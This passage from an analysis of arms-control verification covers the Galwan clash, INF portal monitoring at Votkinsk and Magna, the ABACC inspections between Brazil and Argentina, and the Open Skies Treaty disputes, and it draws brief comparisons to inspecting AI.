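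The weakness was that the two governments have never fully agreed on where the line runs. In the 1996 agreement, they recognised that some provisions depended on a common understanding of the line, and they agreed to exchange maps. They exchanged maps of the middle section but failed to do so for the western one, which includes the Galwan valley. A patrol there could enter what the other side considered its own territory while believing it was following the rules.

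In spring 2020 China moved large forces towards the western part of the line. India's foreign minister, Subrahmanyam Jaishankar, later said that Beijing had given five different explanations for the move. On the night of 15 June soldiers fought with stones and clubs in the Galwan valley. Twenty Indian soldiers died and, according to China, four Chinese. These were the first deaths in a clash on the border since 1975. Each government accused the other's troops of crossing the line.

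Jaishankar said the Indian soldiers had carried firearms but had not used them, in keeping with the border agreements. The rule against shooting may therefore have prevented a larger battle, but soldiers found other ways to fight, and some died. The restraint weakened afterwards. By September 2020 India had given its commanders more freedom to use firearms, and that month each side accused the other of firing warning shots. The two countries reached a new arrangement on patrols in October 2024, but they still have no agreed line.

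### Why some measures lasted

| Measure | Clear rules | Regular contact between practitioners | Shared interest in avoiding accidents | Wish to change the status quo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna Document | Precise numbers, with exceptions that allow splitting and surprise | Inspections until 2020 and yearly meetings | Strong in the 1990s, weak after 2014 | Yes: Russia used force to take Ukrainian territory |
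| Incidents at Sea | Plain rules of conduct, no fixed distances | Yearly reviews by naval officers | Strong, as both navies could lose ships and crews | Rarely; the 1988 collision is an exception |
| India-Pakistan nuclear lists | One list on one date, no checks | Little, because diplomats deliver the lists | Strong, because of fallout and retaliation | Yes over Kashmir, but not over the listed sites |
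| China-India border agreements | Precise numbers, but no agreed line | Frequent meetings of local commanders | Partial; both sides held back from shooting | Each side accuses the other |

Precise rules do not explain why some of these measures worked better than others. The Vienna Document has by far the most detailed rules, and it failed when Ukraine needed it, while the Incidents at Sea Agreement leaves much to captains' judgement. Regular contact also explains little by itself. Chinese and Indian commanders met often before the deaths at Galwan, whereas the nuclear lists have lasted with hardly any contact between experts. Contact seems to help when the people who meet can solve the problem, as naval officers can when they agree on how ships should pass each other safely. Colonels who meet at a disputed border cannot decide where it runs.

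A shared interest in avoiding accidents matters more, but only if the danger is an accident. Russia's government invaded Ukraine in February 2022 deliberately, not because of a misunderstanding that a better notice could have cleared up, so it had every reason to call its preparations an exercise.

A government's wish to change the status quo is the explanation that best fits the failures, but India and Pakistan show that a measure can survive it. They have disputed Kashmir since 1947, yet they have kept exchanging lists of nuclear facilities through several rounds of fighting. Attacking a reactor would bring neither country closer to controlling Kashmir, so the promise not to do so hardly limits them in that dispute. The Vienna Document and the China-India agreements, by contrast, restrict the same troops that a government would use to take territory, so keeping those promises would hinder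 a government that had decided to take it.

Four cases are too few to prove a rule, and governments may choose easy subjects for agreements they expect to last. Still, the comparison gives rival negotiators a reason to start with a danger that both sides want to avoid and neither can use as leverage. If they also want warning of a deliberate breach, they need inspections that the suspect cannot postpone, and enough of them to last through a crisis.

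## Letting a rival's inspectors into sensitive sites

Aerial photographs can show how many buildings a missile factory has, but not how many missiles are inside them. Inspectors on the ground can measure a missile, sample nuclear material, go through a plant's accounts and question the staff, and they can stay for years.

Gerard Smith negotiated the 1972 treaty on missile defences for President Nixon. According to the Los Angeles Times' *To Catch a Treaty Cheater*, he once testified that he would rather monitor the treaty by national technical means, such as satellites, than by on-site inspection, because inspections could raise ambiguities of their own. He had a point, since inspectors who are kept waiting for an hour outside a locked door can come away with suspicions that satellite photographs would not have raised.

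Inspectors also mostly visit places that the host has declared. Mauricio Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failure of the strongest nuclear verification systems, though this finding can't account for undetected violations. An earlier International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) system, which concentrated on declared nuclear plants, repeatedly missed undeclared ones.

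A government that accepts inspectors still has to agree with its rival on who they are, how often they come, how far inside they may go and what the host may keep covered. Managed access rules let inspectors answer their question while the host shields unrelated secrets. A simple version appears in the US State Department's *START Treaty Annex 1 to the Inspection Protocol*, part of a 1991 American-Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. Under its procedures, inspectors have no need to look under the cover of an object too small to hold an item the treaty limits.

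### Living at the gate of a missile factory

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the longer-range SS-25. Workers at Votkinsk, a closed city, had assembled both. The two missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters and railcars, so inspectors had to tell them apart by the length of the second stage inside a closed canister. That stage was 2.87 metres long on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres on the SS-25, according to FAS's *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of the official American history.

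The treaty allowed each side to station up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's plants, day and night, for up to 13 years. The Americans could patrol the perimeter at Votkinsk and watch the exits, but they could not go in. Soviet negotiators had proposed letting the Americans weigh, measure and take images of any railcar large and heavy enough to carry a banned missile. Eight times a year, the inspectors could also pick a missile and have its canister opened.

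Like random observation flights, the eight openings were better at exposing large-scale cheating than a single violation. Suppose the plant shipped 80 missiles a year, an invented figure. The inspectors would have a 10 percent chance of finding a single disguised SS-20. If ten of the missiles were SS-20s, the chance of finding at least one would be 67 percent, and if thirty were, it would be 98 percent. The inspectors would probably have detected a force large enough to matter within a year. But they had to save some openings, because once they had used all eight they could not demand another until the next treaty year. X-raying every missile would remove the need to save openings.

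Soviet inspectors had a simpler job at Magna, Utah, where the Hercules company had made rocket motors for the banned American Pershing II missile. The United States made no permitted missile that could pass for a Pershing II, but it opened the plant for reciprocity. Hercules still ran a private business there, with 400 to 500 vehicles going in and out each week, and it had to accept a two-mile double fence and a special road for large loads. The inspectors used a tape and a measuring rod to check whether a cargo exceeded 3.68 metres in length and 1.02 metres in diameter, the size of the Pershing II's first stage. They could have installed an X-ray machine but chose not to.

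Reciprocity also affected daily life. Soviet officials at Votkinsk often brought up the treatment of their colleagues in Utah, so the American commanders visited Magna to see it for themselves. The Soviet inspectors there lived in a new apartment complex with a swimming pool and a tennis court. The Americans at Votkinsk had about two and a half acres next to the factory, and a nurse who worked there recalled that they had to ask 24 hours ahead to leave the site. The host often refused these requests, according to FAS's history.

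Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari of the Alva Myrdal Centre, a nuclear disarmament institute at Uppsala University, write in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that thirty Americans lived beside the factory for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. The official history supports the outline, but thirty was the maximum, the first team had 24 members, and the missiles left by rail. Thirteen years is about right for the INF Treaty, whose monitoring ended on 31 May 2001, according to a fact sheet from the Pentagon agency DTRA, *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*. But Americans stayed at Votkinsk under START until December 2009, more than 21 years after the first team arrived.

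Monitoring the exits worked because a missile is too big to remove unnoticed. The host could keep its production lines secret while the inspectors learned what they needed to know, but the inspectors could not rule out a second factory elsewhere. A trained AI model would be much harder to stop at the exits, because someone could send it out over a network cable.

### The quarrel over the X-ray machine

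The American X-ray machine, CargoScan, was the only part of the inspection system that fell behind schedule. The two governments signed detailed rules for it on 21 December 1989, and technicians installed the X-ray source in January. The Americans declared the machine ready in February, but Soviet officials disagreed and raised questions about radiation safety, the joint operating procedures and the storage of images on magnetic tape.

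These questions reflected a worry about secrets. The Soviets wanted the machine to photograph only as much of the missile as it needed to establish the dimensions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sends Arms Pact Protest to Soviets* (1990). Justin Lifflander, one of the inspectors, recalls in The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (2015) that the Soviets also feared harm to the missile's solid fuel.

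On 1 March 1990, a railcar carrying a missile left the plant. The American commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, had it measured and asked to scan it, but the Soviets refused. Both sides agreed to park the railcar in a building inside the American compound and watched it together for eight days while their governments talked. Lifflander recalls that the Soviet guards put down their rifles and threw a foam football around with the inspectors.

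Both sides were also under pressure at home. The factory's fines for late delivery had reached $27,000, according to Lifflander. In Washington, Senator Jesse Helms and other opponents of the treaty cited the delay as proof that nobody could verify such agreements.

On 9 March the Soviets announced that the missile would leave without a scan, and that others would follow. Peterson declared that they had denied the United States its rights. He then used another treaty procedure and asked them to open the canister. They did, and the inspectors, using flashlights, saw three stages, as on an SS-25. Two more railcars left without a scan, after measurements by hand.

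Secretary of State James Baker protested to Foreign Minister Shevardnadze. Experts from Washington and Moscow then spent five days at the plant. They settled on technical and operating changes that met the Soviet concerns and kept the machine within the agreed rules. By the end of March the Americans were scanning missiles.

The quarrel ended quickly partly because the inspectors had a second way to answer their question, the right to open a canister. Without it, they would have had to choose between trusting the Soviets about three missiles and accusing them of cheating. The United States also helped by calling the incident an "ambiguity" and not a violation. UNIDIR's *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (2019) concludes from several treaties that technical fixes work best when both parties want to avoid a political dispute. Both did in March 1990, when they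 were negotiating a larger treaty on long-range missiles.

Under START, monitors stayed at Votkinsk but could not use X-ray imaging. They went back to measuring canisters and looking inside them, and recorded the unique identifier on each missile.

### How two presidents opened their enrichment plants

In October 1985 a Brazilian air force plane on its way to Chile left its route and flew twice over Pilcaniyeu, an Argentine uranium enrichment plant. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and can produce either reactor fuel or material for a bomb. Pilcaniyeu was not under international inspection, and Brazil had a secret enrichment programme of its own. The Wilson Center's *Resolving the Dilemma of Nuclear Mistrust* describes Argentine documents that mention the flight.

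A month later President Raúl Alfonsín of Argentina proposed mutual inspections to his Brazilian counterpart, José Sarney. Sarney agreed only to a working group. The next summer a Brazilian newspaper reported that someone had dug shafts for a nuclear test at Serra do Cachimbo in the Amazon. Alfonsín responded by inviting Sarney to Pilcaniyeu, and Sarney went in July 1987. Before Brazil announced that it could enrich uranium, Sarney sent an ambassador to Buenos Aires with the news. In April 1988 he showed Alfonsín the Brazilian pilot plant at Aramar.

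A president could not learn from a tour how much uranium a plant had enriched. But after the visits, neither government could treat the plant's existence as a secret, and engineers could visit more easily. The two countries' experts also had time to get to know each other before anyone asked them to design an inspection system.

By 1990 Argentina and Brazil had drafted a common system of nuclear accounts. Originally, each country's nuclear commission was going to inspect the other's plants. The negotiators came to worry that if Brazilian officials found something odd in Argentina, the two governments would immediately be in conflict. In 1991 the two countries instead created a joint body, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). *“A verification cotton” between crystals* (2025), a history based on archives and interviews, takes its title from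 a Brazilian expert's comparison of the agency to cotton between two fragile crystals. The agency also served as a buffer between Brazil and the IAEA, whose inspectors some Brazilians suspected of industrial espionage.

Argentines inspect plants in Brazil, and Brazilians inspect plants in Argentina. Each country nominates its inspectors, who keep their ordinary jobs in the nuclear industry and work for the agency only on missions. A permanent staff of six Argentines and six Brazilians plans the visits and judges the results. The two top officials swap posts every year. In 2024 the agency carried out 173 visits, according to ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025):

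| | Argentina | Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| Full checks of a plant's nuclear material | 30 | 18 |
| Interim and short-notice inspections | 20 | 27 |
| Unannounced inspections | 2 | 15 |
| Visits to compare a plant with its declared design | 39 | 22 |
| Days of inspectors' work on the inspections | 156 | 387 |

Inspectors spent far more working days in Brazil than in Argentina, mainly because they stayed almost continuously at one power station that was moving used fuel into dry storage from April to September. Between visits, the agency relied on 47 of its own cameras and 1,265 seals. It found no evidence of a breach in either country. According to ABACC's website, the agency made 119 inspections in 2025, not counting design visits, seven more than the year before.

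The division of labour is clever because inspectors from the other country's industry can recognise a suspicious pipe and have a national reason to look for one, but a joint staff decides what the finding means. The system is also cheap. *ABACC to the future* (Dunlap, 2022) puts the budget at about $5 million a year. At that level, each visit in 2024 would have cost roughly $29,000, including staff and equipment.

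The two governments could collude, since they choose and pay everyone involved. In the 1980s, some American and European observers feared that Brazil and Argentina might build a bomb together. The IAEA therefore inspects the plants as well, under an agreement with both countries and ABACC that took effect in 1994. ABACC's current secretary, Marco Marzo, recalls that ABACC needed three years to convince the IAEA that it could do serious technical work.

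The agency is weaker evidence for what inspection can do between enemies, because relations between Brazil and Argentina had improved before they founded it. They settled a long quarrel over dams in 1979, Brazil quietly helped Argentina in the Falklands War of 1982, and both countries had returned to civilian rule by 1985. Two of the agency's directors told Dunlap that founding it had required mutual confidence, compatible technical systems and a willingness to accept strict inspections. One thought parts of the model could work in the Middle East, but the other was more doubtful.

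### What Brazil covered at Resende

When IAEA inspectors visited Brazil's new enrichment plant at Resende in April 2004, they could not see many parts of its centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that separate uranium isotopes. Brazil said its design was up to 30 percent more efficient than earlier ones and that competitors would copy it. Arms Control Today reported that Brazil offered to let inspectors test the uranium entering and leaving the plant, and the area around it. The IAEA wanted to see more, to make sure nobody was diverting material to a weapon.

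Brazil's offer makes sense as bookkeeping. Suppose the operator feeds in 1,000 kilograms of natural uranium, of which 0.711 percent is uranium-235, and gets 111 kilograms of fuel enriched to 4 percent and 889 kilograms of waste at 0.3 percent. The uranium-235 has to balance:

7.11 kg in the feed = 4.44 kg in the fuel + 2.67 kg in the waste

Inspectors can check this with scales and samples, without seeing a centrifuge. If they found only 100 kilograms of fuel, they would know that about 0.44 kilograms of uranium-235 was missing.

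An operator could feed undeclared uranium into the plant through one extra pipe and draw it off through another, and the declared amounts would still balance. To rule this out, inspectors have to see how the pipes run. On 19 October 2004 Brazil showed them the pipes and valves but kept other centrifuge parts behind panels, according to Arms Control Today (2004). IAEA technicians returned in mid-November to verify the plant's design. Arms Control Today's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005) reported that the agency then accepted an inspection plan. The plant opened in May 2006.

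The panels left another suspicion unresolved. Arms Control Today's *Brazil as Litmus Test* mentions persistent rumours that Brazil was hiding a centrifuge design it had covertly obtained from the European company Urenco or from Pakistan. If so, Brazil was using the panels to hide where the design came from rather than to protect its own invention. Inspectors could still verify that no uranium was being diverted, because that did not depend on who had designed the centrifuges. But anyone investigating the nuclear black market would have learned little from the visible pipes. Whether covers are acceptable therefore depends on what an inspection is meant to establish, and the parties need to agree on that first.

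### Russian inspectors at a drug company

In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran an institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described a huge secret Soviet biological weapons programme, much of it in nominally civilian laboratories. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the programme had continued in breach of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which has no routine inspections.

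In a joint statement that September, the United States, Britain and Russia agreed to open their non-military biological sites to each other at any time. Visitors would have unrestricted access and could take samples, interview staff and make recordings, as long as they respected commercial secrets. Western teams would go to Russia first. Visits to military sites would follow once a working group had agreed on rules.

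American and British teams visited civilian sites in Russia in late 1993 and early 1994. Russian teams then visited an American animal disease laboratory, two plants owned by the drug company Pfizer, and the British vaccine maker Evans Medical. The US Army had built one of the Pfizer plants, at Vigo in Indiana, to produce biological weapons during the Second World War, and Pfizer had taken it over after the war to make antibiotics.

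It was hard to establish that a plant was not making biological weapons. The fermenters that grow microbes for antibiotics or vaccines can also grow them for weapons, and an operator can empty and sterilise the equipment before inspectors arrive. Inspectors therefore had to rely on indirect signs, such as unusual capacity, heavy protection against leaks or a site's history. A plant like Vigo looked suspicious by some of these signs, although it had been making ordinary drugs for decades. To dispel the suspicion, a company would have had to explain in detail the processes it most wanted to keep from competitors.

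The arrangement was also less equal than it looked. In Russia the visitors were investigating a state programme that the president had admitted, while in the United States and Britain they were visiting private firms that had no part in the dispute and little to gain from helping. Hercules had also accepted inspectors, but it was a defence contractor, and the Soviet inspectors at its gate only had to take measurements.

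The negotiators never agreed on rules for military sites, and the process had lapsed by the mid-1990s. Russia's military laboratories, where Western suspicions were strongest, stayed closed. Better protection for Pfizer's secrets would not have opened them, so the visits are only partial evidence that a dual-use industry cannot be inspected.

Chemical companies accept international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, although many of their plants could also be misused. Inspectors can look for listed chemicals, some of which, such as the nerve agent sarin, have no real civilian use. In biology, inspectors often have no such substance to look for, because researchers need dangerous microbes to develop vaccines against them.

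The drug industry remained wary. In July 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, partly because it feared they would expose companies' confidential information. Wan and colleagues blame a lack of political will among the major powers, which is part of the explanation. American officials also argued that the proposed visits would be unlikely to catch cheating, and the experience of 1994 gave some support to that argument.

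### Who does the inspecting

A government can send its own inspectors or leave the job to an institution. Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 99 verification mechanisms from 33 treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. In bilateral treaties, the parties inspect each other in about 95 percent of cases and use an institution's inspectors in 4.9 percent. Multilateral treaties use an institution's inspectors in 47.4 percent of cases. If each mechanism is either bilateral or multilateral, these percentages imply that institutions inspect in 3 of 61 bilateral mechanisms and 18 of 38 multilateral ones.

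Andersson Sundén and colleagues explain the difference mainly by the number of pairs of inspector and host. Two states form only two, one in each direction. The 34 parties that Open Skies once had could form 1,122, and a treaty with 190 parties could form almost 36,000. An institution replaces all these pairs with one set of inspectors, whose findings are harder for a government to dismiss as a rival's propaganda. Institutions also use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other.

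The pattern shows what states have usually agreed to. The data do not record whether a mechanism caught anyone cheating, so they cannot show which mechanisms work best. The 99 mechanisms are also not independent cases. Each treaty contributes three on average, and many of the bilateral ones come from a short series of treaties between Washington and Moscow, which may have copied their own earlier texts. A study of treaties with verification also leaves out agreements that failed because the parties could not agree on who would inspect.

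More than half of the multilateral mechanisms have no institutional inspectors. Dozens of states can manage without them by dividing up quotas, as they do under Open Skies. Two states can also set up an institution and still send their own people, as with ABACC. An institution does not guarantee neutrality either, since the CIA reportedly used UN inspections in Iraq.

At least one of the centre's other findings needs a caveat. Article XV of the CFE Treaty, which had 22 original signatories, bans both interference with national technical means and concealment from them. But in the centre's data, all ten clauses against interference and all seven against concealment come from bilateral treaties, so the database must either omit the CFE Treaty or classify it differently.

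Precedent favours two rivals, such as the United States and China, sending their own inspectors. It is almost evenly split on this for agreements with many members, although Andersson Sundén and colleagues use the same figures to argue for a new international AI inspectorate.

### The end of New START

Russia's inspection rights at American missile plants ended in 2001, but Americans continued to monitor the Russian plant at Votkinsk. By 2009 Moscow was citing this imbalance as a reason to drop the monitoring from START's successor, according to RIA Novosti (2009). Washington wanted to keep it because Votkinsk made all of Russia's intercontinental missiles. Moscow prevailed, and AFP's *US, Russia uphold 'spirit' of expiring nuclear pact* (2009) reported that the last 20 American inspectors left on 4 December 2009.

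The New START treaty took effect in 2011 and replaced the permanent monitors with notices, which each side had to send within 48 hours of a missile leaving a factory. It also allowed up to 18 inspections a year. On some of these, inspectors chose a missile and counted its warheads. According to NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, the host could cover the warheads, but each needed its own cover. The inspectors could therefore count them without seeing their exact shape.

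New START inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. In January 2023 the United States declared that Russia was breaking the treaty by refusing them, and in February President Putin suspended Russia's participation. Both sides' inspection rights ended when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, almost six years after either had last used them.

The Week's *US, Russia restart military dialogue as treaty ends* reports that American and Russian envoys in Abu Dhabi had nearly agreed to keep observing the treaty, but President Trump called for a new and better one instead of an extension. Putin had proposed that both countries keep their arsenals at existing levels for a time. On the day the treaty ended, the two countries announced that their senior officers would resume regular talks. Even if both governments voluntarily kept to the old limits, their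 satellites could count silos and submarines but not the warheads on each missile.

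## Handling disputes, and how Open Skies lost the United States and Russia

The Treaty on Open Skies has no judge and no penalties. A government that thinks another is breaking the rules raises the matter in direct talks. If these fail, it can go to the OSCC. According to the OSCE's *Open Skies Consultative Commission*, the OSCC considers questions of compliance and tries to resolve differences of interpretation. It decides by consensus, so it cannot find against a state that disagrees. The parties also hold a review conference every five years, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

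If these talks don't resolve a dispute, a state can restrict the other side's flights in return or leave the treaty with six months' notice, and the United States eventually did both.

Talks worked best on technical disputes. Sokov (2021) mentions in *The U.S. Withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty* that Russia lifted an altitude restriction over Chechnya in 2016, and that American compliance reports listed several other complaints as resolved. Other disputes lasted for years, especially those over territorial claims.

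### Kaliningrad, Alaska and Hawaii

Kaliningrad is a Russian exclave on the Baltic coast, between Poland and Lithuania. In April 2014 a Polish mission flew about 1,500 kilometres over it, going back and forth in parallel lines, and badly disrupted civilian air traffic. Russia then limited flights over the exclave to 500 kilometres.

The treaty lets a host set maximum flight distances but gives observation flights priority over regular air traffic. Jones (2021), a former Canadian delegate to the treaty negotiations, argues in *Making a Better Treaty on Open Skies* that Russia stretched the distance rules to the breaking point. Russia replied that it was protecting air traffic, and that observers could still cover Kaliningrad more densely than Russia could cover Alaska under the American flight limit.

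The arithmetic supports Russia's comparison. Kaliningrad covers about 15,000 square kilometres. The American panoramic camera photographs a strip 23 kilometres wide, so a 500-kilometre flight could cover about three quarters of the region. Alaska is more than a hundred times larger, and even a 7,200-kilometre flight, the longest the parties allowed over Russia, would cover only about a tenth of it.

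An aircraft flying below the clouds, however, could observe a strip only 5 kilometres wide, so a 500-kilometre flight would cover 17 percent of Kaliningrad, while the Polish route could have covered half. The limit therefore mattered most in bad weather. It also set a bad precedent, because a state that can invent a limit for one region can do the same wherever it has most to hide.

The United States restricted Russian flights over Alaska and Hawaii. Jones describes both restrictions as retaliation, but Russia cited the Alaskan one as a precedent for its own, which would mean the Alaskan restriction came before Russia's. The Hawaiian restriction dates from 2017, according to a 2020 overview by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Russia also complained that the United States would not let its crews land at certain bases to rest. American compliance reports continued to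 describe the United States as in compliance.

In February 2020 Russia let Estonia, Lithuania and the United States fly 505 kilometres over Kaliningrad. The extra five kilometres had no military value, but Jones and Sokov both take them as a sign that Moscow was ready to relax its 500-kilometre limit. By then, the press had been reporting for months that Washington had decided to leave the treaty.

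Russia's most damaging restriction may have been a shorter one. In September 2019 it refused the second part of an observation flight during a large military exercise, Tsentr-2019, saying it could not keep the aircraft safe in such crowded airspace. The treaty does allow restrictions for flight safety. But neighbours most need to observe a country during a large exercise, and a host that can cite the exercise as a reason to refuse can avoid observation whenever it matters. Jankowski, a Polish diplomat at NATO, wrote in *How to Save the Open Skies Treaty* (2020) that the refusal worsened existing worries about Russia's compliance.

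### Borders that the parties do not agree on

In 2008, after a war with Georgia, Russia recognised two breakaway Georgian regions, Abkhazia and South Ossetia, as independent states. Most other countries still regard them as part of Georgia. Russia argued that neither region had joined the treaty, so it applied the 10-kilometre rule for borders with non-parties and closed a strip on its own side of both borders. Its critics answered that the rule did not apply because these were borders with Georgia, which is a party.

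Each side's reading follows from its view of who owns the two regions. The military loss was small. The two borders together are well under 1,000 kilometres long, so the strip makes up less than a tenth of 1 percent of Russia. The political stakes were higher, because a government that accepted the closure would have been treating Abkhazia and South Ossetia as states.

Georgia refused Russian flights over its territory from 2012. The treaty does not let a party suspend its obligations towards just one other party, so Georgia was breaking the rules too. The other parties avoided a confrontation by arranging the yearly distribution of flights so that Russia had none over Georgia. When the parties planned the 2018 flights, Russia asked for one anyway. Georgia withheld its consent to the whole distribution, and the treaty's regular flights stopped for a year.

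Both sides came close to a trade. In 2018 Russia allowed flights along the two borders again and did not ask for a flight over Georgia. Regular flights resumed in 2019. But Georgia still would not admit Russian aircraft, so Russia closed the strip again.

A veto of this kind becomes more likely as an agreement gains members. If each of 34 parties has a 1 percent chance of blocking the distribution in any given year, the chance that at least one does so is about 29 percent, compared with 2 percent for an agreement between two states. The treaty had a fallback for disagreements about one state's flights, but it did not protect the distribution as a whole.

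After annexing Crimea in 2014, Russia insisted that any request to fly over the peninsula go to Moscow as part of a flight over Russia. It also named an airfield there as a refuelling stop. The other parties refused, because using the airfield would have implied that Crimea was Russian. At the October 2020 review conference, Ukraine asked the parties to resume applying the treaty to all Ukrainian territory, according to Ukrinform's *MFA*. Turkey, which disputes the status of Cyprus with Greece, similarly restricted flights over the island.

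Jones suggests letting a neutral country's aircraft photograph disputed areas, under an agreement that the flight does not imply recognition of anyone's claim. Both claimants would automatically get the pictures. For Georgia, he proposes that Russia stop applying the 10-kilometre rule in return for the right to fly over Georgia again. These ideas would require little of the parties, but he doubts such a trade could work for Crimea. Russia was using the treaty's procedures to gain recognition of its claims, and a neutral formula would have taken that benefit away.

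### The American case for leaving

Secretary of State Mike Pompeo announced the American withdrawal on 21 May 2020, accusing Russia of violating the treaty for years and of turning it into a weapon. President Trump said the United States would stay out until Russia complied, according to Shephard Media's *US pulls out of Treaty on Open Skies*.

The US accusation that Russia had violated the treaty had a factual basis, but its wording had changed more than Russia's conduct. Under President Obama, the State Department's annual compliance reports listed Russia's restrictions as "concerns". The 2018 report, the first prepared entirely under President Trump, called some of the same restrictions violations. According to Sokov, the Obama administration had reportedly come close to making the same accusation in 2016. Most of Russia stayed open to flights. By the spring of 2020 the United States had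 made 181 flights over Russia and Belarus, and Russia had made 77 over the United States. Russia's restrictions justified pressure on Moscow, but they had not stopped the treaty from working.

Pompeo also said Russia appeared to be using the images to help aim precision-guided conventional weapons at critical infrastructure in the United States and Europe. Senior officers had raised similar worries under Obama. In 2016 Lieutenant General Vincent Stewart, who ran the Defense Intelligence Agency, told a congressional committee that Russia was collecting "incredible foundational intelligence" on American infrastructure, bases and ports.

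Jones answers that American negotiators had themselves insisted on the right to photograph anything, over Soviet objections. He is right, but he also claims that states may use the images for any purpose. The treaty text he quotes limits their use to the purposes of the treaty, which hardly include planning missile strikes. Such misuse is difficult to prove because outsiders cannot see what Russian analysts do with the images. Ports and power stations do not move, so Russia could also photograph them from space, but its fleet of reconnaissance satellites had been shrinking, so the flights probably helped somewhat.

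President George H. W. Bush later wrote that he had expected the Soviets to learn little from flights over a country as open as the United States, while the United States had much to learn about the Soviet Union. By 2020, the Trump administration, which already had excellent satellites, gave more weight to what Russia might learn.

Satellites were the strongest practical argument for leaving, although they differ from aircraft in more than the sharpness of their pictures:

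| | A government's own satellites | Commercial satellites | Open Skies aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail | Reportedly as fine as 10 cm for American ones | Varies, but much sharper than in the 1990s | 30 cm by the treaty's definition |
| Warning to the observed state | No notice, though orbits are predictable | No notice, though orbits are predictable | At least 96 hours |
| Clouds | Block optical cameras but not radar | Block optical cameras but not radar | Crews can often fly below them |
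| How often | Many passes a year | As often as the customer can pay | A limited number of flights a year |
| Sharing the pictures | Secrecy often prevents it | Easy, but a sceptic may distrust the supplier | Any party can buy a copy, and the host already has one |
| Contact between armed forces | None | None | On every mission |

Jones adds that aircraft, unlike most satellites, can linger over an area, though the treaty's ban on circling limits this advantage. The Polish crew over Kaliningrad came close to lingering by flying parallel lines.

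The United States already had excellent satellites when it signed the treaty in 1992, so they do not explain why it changed its mind, although they meant it would have lost little intelligence by giving up the flights. Commercial satellite images have made more difference, because they give smaller allies an alternative to both American intelligence and their own flights.

The last argument was about money. The two American OC-135B observation aircraft were old and still used film. In May 2018, Defense Secretary James Mattis wrote to a senator that the United States had completed only 64 percent of its scheduled flights over Russia in 2017, and he blamed the condition of the aircraft. If he was right, maintenance problems probably prevented more American flights that year than Russian refusals did. Mattis still thought staying in the treaty was in the country's best interests.

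*U.S. Completes Open Skies Treaty Withdrawal* (Reif and Bugos, 2020) reports that Congress provided $41.5 million for modernisation in the 2020 fiscal year, and that the Air Force planned to ask for another $76 million to replace the aircraft. The Pentagon stopped the funding in early 2020. These sums were not the full price of new aircraft, but $76 million is about 0.01 percent of an annual defence budget of roughly $700 billion. Pompeo argued that matching Russia's equipment would make the distrust worse, not that the United States could not afford it.

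### The case for staying

Eleven European governments, most of them NATO members, publicly regretted the American decision. They acknowledged Russia's violations but said the treaty still worked and was useful. Jankowski made the same case from a Polish point of view, writing that the flights let states without significant satellites monitor powerful neighbours, especially Russia. The European members mainly wanted to observe Russian territory, so they could go on flying without the United States only if Russia stayed in the treaty.

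Supporters also pointed to the shareable pictures from the crisis flights of 2014 and 2018, and this argument holds up well. Their claim that diplomats were already resolving the disputes is only partly true. For years the parties had kept the disputes from getting worse, but they had not settled the hardest ones. American and Russian officials held direct talks in a small group in 2016 and 2017. Russia lifted the Chechen restriction, briefly reopened the strip beside Georgia and showed some flexibility on Kaliningrad. But it closed the strip again in 2019, and nobody had a solution for Crimea. The refusal during Tsentr-2019 also came when Moscow had good reason to cooperate.

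Withdrawing from the treaty was easy for the United States and hard to reverse. Congress had passed a law requiring the administration to give it 120 days' warning before notifying the other parties, but Pompeo did not comply. When Trump signed the law, he said such provisions could not override the president's constitutional powers. *U.S. Withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty* (Krepon, 2020) includes an analysis by the law professor David Koplow, who thought a court could have decided either way because no earlier case had involved a direct conflict between a president's decision to leave a treaty and an act of Congress.

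Jones proposed that the other parties stop the clock just before the withdrawal took effect on 22 November 2020, as the delegates in Stockholm had done in 1986. This would have given Joe Biden, who had won the election that month, time to take office and cancel the withdrawal. The idea reportedly came up in Vienna, but the parties did not adopt it.

On the usual view, rejoining would have required a new two-thirds vote in the Senate. Koplow mentions law professor Jean Galbraith's theory that the Senate's original consent remains valid, so a president can rejoin without another vote. Biden had called Trump's decision to withdraw short-sighted, but he did not test this theory. On 31 March 2021 his State Department told allies that rejoining a treaty Russia was still violating would send the "wrong message", and on 27 May it told Moscow that the United States would not return. Sokov suspects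 that the political damage rejoining would have caused Biden at home was at least as important.

### Russia's demands and its exit

At first, Russia said the treaty was still useful to all its members. Two Russian experts, Yevgeni Buzhinski and Oleg Shakirov, argued for staying because only 14 percent of Russia's flights had gone over the United States. Since Russia had flown over the United States 77 times, this implies about 470 flights over other countries. But in June 2020 Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov said that the chance to observe American territory had been the key condition for Russia's ratification.

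In November Lavrov set two conditions for staying. The remaining parties would have to promise in writing that they would not pass data on flights over Russia to the United States. They would also have to promise that Russia could fly over all their territory, including American bases. Graef, in *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies*, traces what happened next:

- On 11 December Russia submitted a draft decision to the OSCC, which was due to discuss it on 25 January 2021.
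- On 17 December President Putin said Russia could not let NATO members make flights that would give everything to the Americans.
- On 22 December Russia demanded legally binding acceptance of its draft before 1 January.
- On 30 December sixteen European parties rejected the ultimatum but offered to keep talking in the OSCC.
- On 15 January Russia announced that it was starting its domestic procedures for withdrawal.

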